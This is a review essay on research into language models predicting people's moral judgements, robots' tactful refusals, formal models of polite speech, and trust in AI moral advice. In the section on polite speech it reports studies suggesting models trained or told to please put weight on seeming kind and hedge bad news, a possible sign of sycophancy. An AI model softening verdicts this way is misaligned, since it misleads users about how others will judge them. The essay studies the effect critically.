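The second test in the study was a fairer test of repeated sampling, because the prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. It used 36 questions from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys representative samples of at least 1,000 adults in each country. The questions concern family life and gender roles, and people answer on fixed scales, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Their answers are closer to moral stances than to verdicts on particular acts.

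The organisers published the data in August 2025, after the developers had trained the two models tested, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. But this was the fifth survey in its series, so the models' training data may have included reports of the earlier results. The table gives the distances for all 32 countries pooled.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.52 | 0.55 |
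| Persona prompting | Not tested | 0.37 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Hybrid | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Stated proportions | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Repeated sampling did worst again, so the wording of the earlier prompt can't fully explain why it does poorly. Stated proportions did best, with a distance of 0.13, which is quite good. When each country was scored separately, the hybrid had the lowest earth mover's distance in 21 of the 32 countries for GPT-4.1 and in 26 for Llama.

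The models predicted average answers much less accurately here than on the moral scenarios. Across countries and questions, GPT-4.1's predictions correlated with the real averages at r = 0.60 and Llama's at r = 0.50. But Llama had the smaller mean squared error (0.34, against 0.43 for GPT-4.1), so the models again rank differently on correlation and error.

### Misjudging other cultures

Much larger surveys suggest that models systematically misjudge some countries. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' estimates of the moral values of 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies than about others, and especially inaccurate about the Middle East.

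Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes a study in which participants rated statements about the six moral foundations from 1 to 5. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate the same statements, repeating every question ten times. To compare a model's predictions for a country with the real ratings, they treated each set of six average scores as a point and measured the straight-line distance between the two points. If a model rated a country 0.3 points too high on care, 0.4 too low on purity and correctly on everything else, the distance would be √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5.

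*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, the preprint of the full paper, reports that the GPT models also tended to overestimate overall moral concern in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The models generally overestimated concern for care and underestimated concern for purity.

Dolan reports that the researchers collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, and questioned the models in the local languages too. The models still underestimated moral concern in the non-Western countries, so English prompts don't seem to be the cause. The researchers found a similar pattern with a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries.

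The survey data also have weaknesses. Participants answered online, so they may be more educated and better connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. If that makes their values more Western, the models could be even further from the average person in those countries. People in some countries may also choose high ratings more readily, whatever the question. A model that didn't allow for this habit would seem to underestimate their moral concern.

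In the University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail concludes that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. That seems right for research on cultures the models misjudge, though the GPT models in the study are now old. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that many early or small models had near-zero or negative correlations with human judgements. Advanced models trained to follow instructions did considerably better, but they still matched Western countries best.

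The family values results fit this pattern less well. GPT-4.1 was most accurate about the United States and least accurate about Japan, but it also did badly on France and Denmark. Llama was most accurate about India and South Africa. A model's accuracy about a country may therefore depend on the topic, and accurate predictions of people's attitudes to family life wouldn't show that it can predict their views on purity.

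### From a country to a person

Dillion and colleagues also used persona prompting to test whether Llama could predict individual people's answers. They drew 500 participants from each of the 32 countries and gave the model each person's sex, age, country, education, employment status, religion and type of neighbourhood, from urban to rural. The model then answered all 36 questions as that person.

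Across about 547,000 answers, the model's predictions correlated with people's actual answers at r = 0.28, compared with 0.50 for its predictions of country averages. The individual predictions account for roughly 8% of the variation in people's answers (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Their mean squared error was 1.84, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 1.4 points on a five-point scale, or the distance from "agree" to somewhere between "neutral" and "disagree".

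Some drop was inevitable, since averages are easier to predict than individuals. Even the 0.28 may overstate how much the demographics help. Some statements are more popular than others, so a program could predict some of the variation in answers from each statement's popularity, without any information about the person.

Llama predicted average answers in India and South Africa better than anywhere else, but its predictions for individuals there were among its worst. This may be because people's answers vary more in those countries, which makes any one person harder to predict even when the predicted average is right.

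Demographics are usually a poor guide to one person's stance because people within a group differ so much. Suppose that 60% of women and 50% of men in a country support assisted dying, and that there are equal numbers of women and men. Someone who guesses that everybody supports it will be right 55% of the time. Learning each person's gender won't improve his accuracy, even though the groups differ. His best guess for each woman is still that she supports it, which is right 60% of the time, and either guess about a man has a 50% chance of being right, so his overall accuracy is still 55%.

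Several characteristics together can predict answers better, particularly if one is closely tied to the question. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) found that demographics helped a lot in predicting Americans' answers to a political opinion survey, because they included political affiliation. On their other datasets, demographics generally added little. The personas given to Llama didn't include political affiliation, which might have helped with questions about gender roles.

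### Learning from past judgements

A person's earlier moral judgements should predict her later ones better than her age or gender does. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how particular commenters on r/AmItheAsshole would vote. They used 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 commenters, each of whom had given more than five. The program read a post's title and some representation of the commenter, and predicted whether that commenter would answer YTA or NTA.

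The researchers tested five ways of representing a commenter. One used only an identifying code for each person. Another turned the person's comments on other posts into lists of numbers that roughly capture their meaning, then averaged the lists. The table shows the accuracy of the best method in each test.

| Test | Best accuracy | Accuracy of always answering NTA |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and commenters can both appear in training | 86.1% | 70% |
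| New commenters | 86.0% | 70% |
| New posts | 69.6% | 71% |

The 86% accuracy is not strong evidence that programs can predict individuals. Accuracy hardly changed when the commenters were new, but it fell sharply when the posts were new. The program had probably learned how other people voted on the same posts, which is closer to predicting the crowd than the individual. On new posts, every method was less accurate than a program that always answered NTA.

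The programs had still learned something. On new posts, they scored 53% to 56% on macro F1, a measure that gives both verdicts equal weight. Plepi and colleagues use 50% as their baseline, and always answering NTA would score about 42%. The programs were somewhat able to pick out cases where a commenter would blame the writer, but this led to more mistakes elsewhere.

Measuring how much the personal information helped requires a comparison with a program that reads the same posts but ignores the commenter. Plepi and colleagues made this comparison only in an easier task, in which the program also read the person's comment with the verdict removed and had to infer the verdict. On new posts, the program that used only the text was right 83.0% of the time, and the best program that also used information about the commenter was right 84.2% of the time. This gain of 1.2 percentage points is small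 but statistically significant.

They also conclude that personalisation helps more when the people in the conflict are close. On new posts about family, macro F1 was 65% to 68%, depending on the method, compared with 59% to 62% for posts about strangers, co-workers and other distant relationships. But family conflicts may be easier to judge from a title. The comparison didn't include a program that ignores the commenter, so we can't tell whether knowing the person made the difference. All the programs were also small by current standards, and a modern language model might make better use of a person's history.

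#### Value profiles

Sorensen and colleagues used larger models and included the comparison missing from the Reddit study. One language model uses some of a person's past ratings to write a value profile, a short description of the values that seem to explain them. A second model uses the profile to predict the person's ratings of new items. The profile might describe the friend who moved house alone as someone who takes promises very seriously but forgives people who own up quickly.

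The researchers compared the profiles with the past ratings themselves and with demographics. They measured how much each raised the probability that the model gave to the person's real answer, relative to having no information about the person. For example, if that probability was 50% with no information and 60% with a profile, the gain would be log₂(0.6/0.5), or 0.26 bits. The model was not trained on data from any of the test participants.

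Past ratings improved the predictions significantly on all four large datasets. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the gain. The profiles also gave better predictions than demographics, except on the political survey.

This is the best evidence here that a person's own history predicts their responses better than demographics or no information, but it is limited as evidence about moral judgement. Three of the four large datasets concern political opinions, hate speech and toxic replies from chatbots. The fourth, ValuePrism, contains moral judgements, but its "raters" appear to be individual values rather than people. That would explain why it has no demographics and why each rater comes with a ready-made profile. Predicting which acts a stated value supports is easier than predicting a person, who has many values and doesn't always act on them.

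Sorensen and colleagues also tried sorting raters into a few types. On the political survey, two types captured about half of the useful information about the raters, and eight did about as well as giving each rater a separate profile. The types helped much less on ValuePrism and the hate speech data. If people's moral judgements are like those in the last two datasets, a chatbot couldn't predict much about the friend's judgements by deciding that the friend is, say, the loyal type.

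An advantage of a written profile is that people can read and correct it. The user could tell the chatbot that her friend is less forgiving than described. But the friend may never find out that the profile exists, and someone could also use it to persuade him. Plepi and colleagues recommend telling people how a system uses their data and letting them opt out of decisions based on such inferences. These measures protect the user better than they protect the people she talks about.

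### When people disagree with themselves

Predicting individuals' judgements also assumes that those judgements are stable. Several studies have tested this by asking people which of two patients should get a kidney when only one is available. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), groups of 30 and 82 people answered such questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with some questions repeated in every session. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 404 people gave valid responses in at least three of five sessions. The patients differed in eight ways, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and how much they drank before diagnosis.

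People don't always answer the same question the same way, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose a woman chooses patient A nine times out of ten, with each choice independent of the others. Always predicting A is the best possible strategy, and it will be right 90% of the time. Her answers in two different sessions will match only 82% of the time, because they match only if she chooses A both times (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or B both times (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). A program that seems to make too many mistakes may therefore be nearly as accurate as possible.

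The calculation treats her changes as random. If she has changed her mind, the program should rely only on her recent answers, but if the changes are noise, it should average all her answers. To help tell the two apart, *Moral Change or Noise?* repeated six questions across sessions and twice within each session. Someone who gives different answers within a few minutes is probably wavering, while a shift that lasts several sessions looks more like a change of mind.

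*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) recorded people explaining their choices. While talking, some changed their view of what mattered. Two participants revised their opinion about dependants when the researchers asked for their reasons. Another noticed that they were considering how much the patients could work, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". This participant had begun to treat the ability to work as a sign of how good life would be after the transplant.

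The participants had thought of something new, so these changes don't look like noise. The changes also make it hard to say which answer a model should have predicted. If the friend is angry at first but softens after thinking about why the user forgot, a prediction of anger is right on Saturday night and wrong on Sunday. Some participants also said they needed more information to decide, and a model trained only on their forced choices wouldn't learn that they were unsure.

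### Showing people the split

Chen and colleagues found that people may change their judgements after seeing how forum users had split on a dilemma. They also tested the effect of showing how certain each side was. They used a language model to classify comments on 135 dilemmas as certain or uncertain, and calculated the share of certain comments on each side. Some participants saw only these shares, and others saw them together with the split.

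People who saw only how certain each side was changed their verdict or lost confidence in 10.6% of judgements, twice the rate in the control group. The rate was 12.1% for people who saw both the split and each side's certainty, lower than the 15.9% for those who saw the split alone. One reason may be that some people in the minority were reassured by how sure their own side was. Among participants who saw both, those in the minority wavered less often when their side was at least as certain as the majority. The other side's certainty had no clear effect once they could also see the split.

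The researchers assigned participants to the displays at random, so the displays caused the overall changes. But the levels of certainty came from the forum and differed between dilemmas. People may have kept their view in some dilemmas because the arguments for it were good, which would also explain why commenters on that side sounded certain. Chen and colleagues point out that confident allies can help a minority resist pressure, but can also keep it from correcting a mistaken judgement.

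To be open about disagreement, a chatbot might show the user a predicted split of opinion. The participants in this study saw real votes, but the chatbot's figures could be wrong, and the user would have no easy way to check them. If opinion is divided 50–50 and the model predicts 70–30, the total variation distance is only 0.2, but a user whose view is shown at 30% might drop it even though half of people share it.

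## Tactful refusal and polite speech

Predicting how wrong people will find an act also helps a system decide how firmly to object to it. Suppose the user who broke her promise asks a chatbot to write her friend a message falsely saying she was ill. The chatbot may decline, but if it is as stern as it would be about a fraud, she will probably find the refusal ridiculous. Some of the most direct evidence on how firmly to refuse comes from experiments with robots.

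### Matching the refusal to the request

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, showed 58 Americans videos of a humanoid robot called Pepper teaching two students the game Battleship. Partway through, one student leaves to take a phone call and the other makes an improper request. In the mild version, the student asks for a hint about how to win. In the severe version, the student asks Pepper to check the absent student's wallet for money.

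Pepper refuses either with a question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" The researchers compare these refusals by their face threat, a term from politeness theory. A person's face is the self-image they want others to respect. A moral refusal threatens it by expressing disapproval of the request, and the rebuke does so more openly than the question. The researchers expected people to prefer a refusal whose face threat was proportional to the severity of the request.

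Every participant watched all four combinations and rated the robot after each. The harshness scale ran from 0 (not harsh enough) to 100 (too harsh), so 50 was ideal. The table gives Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the ratings are if the description is true than if it is false.

| Request | Pepper asks a question | Pepper gives a rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | About right (1.4) | Too harsh (88,850) |
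| A look in the wallet | Not harsh enough (2.7) | About right (3.0) |

The pattern fits the prediction, but only one of the four results is strong. People clearly thought it too harsh to rebuke a student for wanting a hint. The other three Bayes factors are close enough to 1 to count as weak evidence. Pepper's likeability also fell clearly only when it rebuked the student. Answering the wallet request with just a question didn't make Pepper less likeable, so Jackson and colleagues advise designers who are unsure to make a robot's response too gentle rather than too harsh.

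Participants did find Pepper too polite after it gave the soft answer to the wallet request, rating its politeness at 67, where 50 was again ideal. But they had already rated it at 60 before anyone asked for anything improper, so part of the problem was Pepper's ordinary manner. Participants also watched the robot refuse somebody else, and the person being refused might mind the rebuke more.

To choose well between the two refusals, a robot has to predict how serious the request will seem to people and how harsh each wording will seem to the person who made it. According to politeness theory, how harsh a refusal seems depends partly on how much power each party has and how well they know each other. Participants saw Pepper and the student as near equals who were familiar but not close. The same rebuke might be harder to take from a machine that the student regarded as a servant.

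An average severity rating isn't always enough, because people may disagree. In the researchers' earlier, unpublished tests, views on whether Pepper could give the hint were spread almost evenly from impermissible to permissible. Someone who thinks it's fine for a beginner to ask for help could find even the gentle question unwarranted. A robot that predicted this disagreement could take extra care.

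Some training data for such predictions already exist. *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu et al., 2022) contains 99,000 moral rules of thumb that annotators wrote about 38,000 chatbot replies. The annotators rated how serious it is to break each rule, from 1 (fine) to 5 (worst), and separately estimated what share of people in the world would agree with it. Separate ratings are useful because a serious breach of a disputed rule may call for a different tone from a minor breach of a rule that everyone accepts. But the annotators were all in the United States and mostly liberal, so their estimates of worldwide agreement are only guesses. The rules are also about chatbots' replies, but a refusal depends on judging the user's request.

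### Replies that weaken a norm

A badly worded reply can annoy people, and it may also weaken their moral norms. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019), participants learned that an experiment had been running all night on one of the laboratory's computers. Half of them then saw a man tell the robot Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the one on the right. The other half saw the same exchange, except that the man told Pepper to inspect the computer.

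Before this exchange, participants rated knocking over a computer at about 2 on a scale from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). Participants who then heard Pepper's question about knocking one over raised their ratings by about one standard deviation more than the control group did, a large effect. Their estimates of how permissible Pepper considered the act rose by about as much.

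The experiment can't show that Pepper's question was responsible. The control group never heard anybody order the robot to knock over a computer, and as Jackson and Williams acknowledge, the order itself may have made the act seem more acceptable. Participants may also have concluded that the computers were broken or unimportant. In that case, they had changed their minds about the computers, and their norm against destroying valuable equipment may not have weakened.

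Jackson and Williams trace the problem to software that asks for clarification as soon as a command is ambiguous, before checking whether the command is acceptable. By asking which computer to knock over, the robot implies that it might do so, even if it would later refuse to knock over either one. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) proposes a solution.

In the Battleship experiment, by contrast, the wording of the refusal made no meaningful difference to how permissible people thought the request was. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this was because neither the question nor the rebuke implied that Pepper would comply. If so, a chatbot can refuse gently without making a request seem more acceptable, as long as it doesn't seem willing to comply. For example, a user might ask which false excuse to give her friend, that she was ill or that her car broke down.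 If the chatbot asks which one he would find easier to believe, it implies that lying to him is acceptable. It could avoid implying this, and be just as mild, by asking whether she really wants to lie to him.

### Informing, being kind and seeming to be both

Pepper had only two ready-made refusals for each request. A system that composes its own replies has to work out what each possible phrase would lead the listener to believe. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned this into a calculation. In their running example, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann privately gives it a score, s, from 0 to 3 hearts, and has to choose a phrase, w. The value of a phrase to her is

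U(w) = ω₁ ln P(s | w) + ω₂ E[V(s) | w] + ω₃ ln P(φ | w) − C(w).

Each part of the formula except the last depends on what Bob will think after hearing w:

- P(s | w) is the probability he gives to the score Ann really has in mind, so ω₁ is the weight she puts on informing him.
- E[V(s) | w] is the score he expects, on the assumption that he is happier the better he thinks the poem was. The weight on this kindness is ω₂.
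- P(φ | w) is the probability he gives to Ann having a particular balance of motives, φ, which runs from 0 (only kindness) to 1 (only information). She chooses the φ she would like him to see in her, and ω₃ is the weight she puts on that appearance.
- C(w) is a small cost for longer phrases.

Ann says phrase w with probability proportional to exp(α × U(w)), so she doesn't always pick the phrase with the highest value. She picks it more often when α is larger. β has the same effect in the earlier model of whose welfare a person counts.

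To predict Bob's beliefs, the model starts with an imaginary listener who takes every phrase literally. It then adds a simple speaker who chooses phrases for that listener, with some mixture of honesty and kindness. Bob interprets Ann's words by asking which score and which mixture would have led such a speaker to say them. If she says "terrible", the poem was almost certainly terrible, since nobody would say that to be nice. If she says "amazing", either the poem was good or Ann was being kind, and he can't easily tell which. Ann chooses her words knowing that he will reason this way.

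#### Three replies to a bad poem

Suppose the poem deserves 0 hearts, and Ann wants Bob to see that she cares about both honesty and his feelings. The beliefs in the table are invented, and they assume that she either cares about both or doesn't. The weights are those Yoon and colleagues estimated for people trying to be both informative and kind: 0.36 on informing, 0.11 on kindness and 0.54 on appearance. The example ignores the cost of longer phrases and sets α to 2.

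| Reply | Probability Bob gives to 0 hearts | Hearts he expects | Probability he gives to her caring about both | Value to Ann | Chance she says it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −1.64 | 12% |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 | −0.72 | 79% |
| "It was amazing" | 0.05 | 2.55 | 0.15 | −1.82 | 9% |

For "It wasn't terrible", the value is 0.36 × ln 0.20 + 0.11 × 1.20 + 0.54 × ln 0.60, or −0.579 + 0.132 − 0.276 = −0.723. This reply scores highest because Bob can best explain it by supposing that Ann cares about being both informative and kind, even though it is neither the most informative reply nor the kindest.

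With these numbers, Ann would never favour "It wasn't terrible" if she cared only about informing Bob and being kind to him. As she gives kindness more weight, her best reply switches straight from the blunt truth to the lie. Her concern with appearances makes the indirect phrase worth choosing.

#### The fit to people's choices

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 Americans. Each read 12 scenarios in which a speaker commenting on someone's work wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants chose the speaker's most likely answer by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". As the researchers had predicted, people chose "It wasn't" most often when the work was bad and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind.

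The model explained 97% of the variation in how often people chose each phrase. A version without kindness explained 96%, and a version without appearance explained 92%. These figures are high partly because some choices are easy to predict. For example, any sensible model will predict that people almost never call a wonderful cake terrible. The researchers therefore also compared the versions with Bayes factors, which penalise unnecessary flexibility. The data were at least 50,000 times more likely under the full model than under its nearest rival, and only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for phrases like "not terrible" when the work deserved 0 hearts.

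| What the speaker wanted | Weight on informing | Weight on kindness | Weight on appearance | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| To be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| To be both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Appearance has the largest weight in every row, although the instructions never mentioned it. The researchers inferred the weights from people's choices, so this could mean that people care a great deal about how they come across, or that something the model leaves out, such as habit, produced the same choices. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* presents a model in which speakers combine this kind of calculation with what their community normally says. Ann may say "It wasn't terrible" partly because people commonly say it.

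The phrase is also less common outside the experiment. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had people and language models write their own replies in the same scenarios. Of the 527 replies that judged the work with an adjective in this way, only 35 used a negation to be polite. People who can write freely have other options, such as praising one part of the work or asking about it. The model could in principle cover these too, but somebody would have to list the possible replies and estimate how a listener would interpret each.

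### Language models as polite speakers

Zhao and Hawkins also gave language models the original multiple-choice task. The larger models chose much as people do, including picking "wasn't terrible" for bad work when the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind. GPT-4o's choices had a rank correlation of 0.75 with people's, compared with 0.11 for the small Llama-3.1-8B. But the models tended to pick a single phrase where people's choices were spread over several, and they sometimes softened bad news even when the speaker's only goal was to inform.

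People comparing the freely written replies preferred the language models' replies to those written by humans in 66% of trials. The preference was strongest when the goal was to be informative, so the models' softening can't have bothered these judges much. However, the judges had not baked the cake or written the poem themselves, and they had no decision to make based on the reply.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, estimated the weights behind language models' choices. They gave the speaker's true opinion as one to five stars, had each model choose among the same eight phrases, and calculated which weights best explained the results.

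When given no instructions about goals, models that reasoned before answering put more weight on seeming informative (φ) than models that didn't, by 0.23 with a small reasoning budget and 0.21 with a medium one. OpenAI and Anthropic models with a small budget also put more weight on actually informing the listener, while Google's Gemini models showed no significant difference. Reasoning may not be the cause, though. The OpenAI comparison was between GPT-4o and o4-mini, which also differ in other ways, and all of these models are now old.

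Instructions affected the language models much more than people. When Murthy and colleagues told the models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, φ dropped sharply, the weight on informing fell and the weight on appearance rose. People in the same position put much more weight on kindness itself, but the models' weight on it stayed low. This pattern is consistent with a speaker trying to look kind without considering how good the listener would feel about the work.

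Murthy and colleagues suggest that this combination could be a signature of sycophancy, but they found it in models they had told to please and have not yet checked for it in models trained to flatter. The weights are also approximate. On held-out choices, their mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, which are a weak baseline.

#### How training changed the weights

The researchers then followed two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through training on two collections of feedback. UltraFeedback, which AI systems produced, rewards truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. Anthropic's HH-RLHF comes from people and rewards helpfulness and harmlessness. With two models, two collections and two training methods, there were eight training runs.

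Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on informing, and training on HH-RLHF led to more weight on kindness, as one would expect from what they reward. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of dataset. Qwen had a higher weight on informing and a lower weight on appearance than Llama with either dataset, and the two models didn't converge with further training.

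If this holds for larger models, a developer who wants a more candid chatbot may make little progress by changing only the feedback. The evidence is thin because it comes from two small models that each saw the feedback only once during this stage. Both had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about where their different weights came from.

#### Morality and politeness in real conversations

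*Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) compared 15,881 real conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 conversations between two people. One program scored every message for how strongly it expressed each of five moral foundations. Another counted markers of politeness, such as hedges, apologies and thanks. The study also measured how closely each message resembled the one before it in vocabulary, grammatical style, politeness and emotional tone, treating resemblance as a sign that the speakers were adapting to each other.

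ChatGPT expressed more moral content than its users on all five moral foundations, with the largest gaps for loyalty and authority. The differences were tiny in conversations between two people. ChatGPT also used more emotional language than its users but slightly less softening language. Moral content was highest in GPT-3.5 and lowest in GPT-4.1 Mini, the newest version in the data.

Mitiaeva and Xiao's most surprising result is that hedges and apologies were followed by greater resemblance in conversations between people (a coefficient of 0.30), but by less when ChatGPT used them (−0.47). They suggest that such softening may not work as a social signal when it comes from an AI. Language that gave the other person some control over the conversation, such as an offer of help phrased as a question, went with greater resemblance in both settings.

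That may be true, but the results could have more ordinary explanations. In the human conversations, two people chatted about set topics, whereas people often use ChatGPT to get something done. If a user gets a tactful, hedged answer about tax and then moves on to another question, her next message will share few words with that answer. Some of ChatGPT's moral language may also come from essays or stories that users asked for. The researchers checked that message length and changes of topic didn't explain the results, but they acknowledge that the two sets of conversations differ in other ways. An experiment that varied only the hedges would be more convincing.

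### Softening the words and changing the verdict

In the polite-speech model, Ann's opinion of the poem is fixed before she speaks, and she chooses only the words. This gives a way to separate tact from dishonesty. Ann is being tactful if her softer words still leave Bob with roughly the right idea of her opinion, and dishonest if they don't.

The same test applies to the broken promise. Suppose a chatbot predicts that the friend would rate the user's broken promise at −2 on the scale from −4 to 4. It could tell her that he was probably counting on her and will be hurt, or that he'll understand. A developer could show each reply to users and ask them to guess the friend's rating. If they guess about −2 after the first reply and 0 after the second, only the second has changed the verdict, as flattery in moral advice tends to do. The developer should score the guesses by absolute error, because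 correlation wouldn't detect a chatbot that made every verdict seem milder by the same amount.

The model also shows why kindness and honesty conflict so easily. In its formula, a phrase is kind only if it makes Bob think better of the poem, which means misleading him when the poem is bad. The weight on appearance separately rewards Ann for making Bob believe that she cares about him. She can do this without misleading him about the poem, but she can also do it when she doesn't care, because the formula doesn't require the motives she projects to be her real ones.

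#### Can vagueness mislead as much as a lie?

One might object that "It wasn't terrible" is no better than a white lie. If the poem deserves 0 hearts, it *was* terrible, and the phrase is literally false. Bob may take it at face value and send the poem to a magazine. If he later complains, Ann can insist that she never called it good, whereas if she had lied and said it was good, he could hold that against her. Yoon and colleagues themselves note that polite phrases can cause serious misunderstandings.

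The best reply is that listeners expect politeness and allow for it. In the model, Bob realises that Ann probably said "not terrible" to be nice, so he concludes that the poem was weak and lowers his guess towards one heart. If she lies and says "amazing", he also allows for politeness, but he learns almost nothing about how good the poem was, because a kind speaker would say that about any poem.

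This makes the vague phrase less misleading than the lie, but it can still mislead. In the worked example, Bob expects 1.2 hearts after "It wasn't terrible" and 2.55 after "It was amazing", when the truth is 0. The defence also assumes that Ann correctly predicts how Bob will interpret the phrase. Someone from a community where people speak more bluntly might not make the same allowance, and a chatbot often knows little about who is reading.

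The defence also fails if the speaker hedges about everything. Suppose half of the poems a chatbot reads are bad, and it hedges on 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The probability that a poem is bad, given a hedge, is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If the chatbot hedges on 60% of the good ones instead, the probability is only 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, and the user learns little from a hedge. This is a realistic worry, because Zhao and Hawkins found that language models rely too heavily on hedging and indirectness even when the news is good.

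How much vagueness to allow should depend partly on what the listener will do with the answer. If Bob only wants to know whether he embarrassed himself at a party, a gentle phrase does little harm. If he is about to pay to have the poem printed, he needs to know that it is bad. The user also needs a clear answer if she is deciding whether to apologise tonight or wait for her friend to calm down. Developers' written rules on honesty also have to settle how much vagueness to allow.

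The people in Yoon's experiment could be kind only through their choice of verdict, because the menus offered nothing else to say. A chatbot can state the verdict plainly and be kind in the rest of the reply. It could tell the user that her friend will probably be angry and that he had nobody else to help him, then offer to help her work out what to say when she rings him.

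## Why people trust moral advice from AI

People tend to say they would be reluctant to take moral advice from an AI. But they often rate an AI's advice at least as highly as a person's when they don't know who wrote it, and a chatbot's advice can change their judgements even when they know it came from a chatbot.

### A Moral Turing Test

A computer passes a Turing test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. A Moral Turing Test limits the conversation to right and wrong, but a machine could fail it just by giving noticeably better answers than people do. Its proposers therefore suggested a comparative version, in which judges only say whose answers are morally better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*.

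The study used ten short scenarios, five about moral wrongs, such as holding a man at gunpoint for drug money, and five about breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight students on an introductory philosophy course explained why each act was or wasn't wrong, and raters picked the best answers. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer to each.

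A sample of 299 adults, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, completed the survey, and 286 passed the checks. They saw the two answers to each scenario side by side and answered questions such as which one they agreed with more and which author seemed more trustworthy. They could express no preference. The researchers hadn't mentioned AI, and only seven participants guessed that a machine had written any of the answers.

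The table shows the average number of times people chose GPT-4 across the ten pairs, minus the average number of times they chose the student. A difference of 2 could mean that someone chose GPT-4 five times and the student three times, with no preference in the other two pairs.

| Quality | GPT-4's average lead |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Participant agrees more | 2.10 |
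| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| More fair | 1.12 |
| More compassionate | −0.01 |

All of these leads except the last are statistically significant. The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The typical participant was right about 70% of the time, although the researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, even though it passed the comparative one.

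Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have identified GPT-4's answers because they were too good. Word choice and length may also have been clues, since 70% of participants said the answers differed in word choice and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had asked GPT-4 to be brief.

### Style or substance

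If people could recognise GPT-4 by its style, they may also have rated it more highly because of that style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the preference for GPT-4 to its style. The original results fit this explanation fairly well, since GPT-4 led most on intelligence and rationality, which formal prose easily suggests, and did not lead on compassion.

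The answers about the gunman show why the question is hard to settle. The student and GPT-4 both condemn him, so the verdict can't explain why someone would prefer one answer to the other. The student complains that he robbed "a hard-working person", while GPT-4 cites the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. GPT-4's answer sounds more educated, but it also gives a better reason, because robbing a lazy person would be wrong too.

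Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder, they rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such findings in Scientific American because the column's questions are so difficult.

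GPT-4o may also have seen some of the columns in training. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. The study also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example, to make the styles more alike. People who compared the two replies without knowing the sources found GPT-4's more useful 57% of the time.

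Most of that preference came from ordinary online participants, who chose GPT-4 59.6% of the time. MBA students chose it 51.3% of the time and a panel of 11 academics and clergy 55.5%, but neither figure differs significantly from an even split. When other participants rated replies one at a time, GPT-4's and Appiah's scored about equally well.

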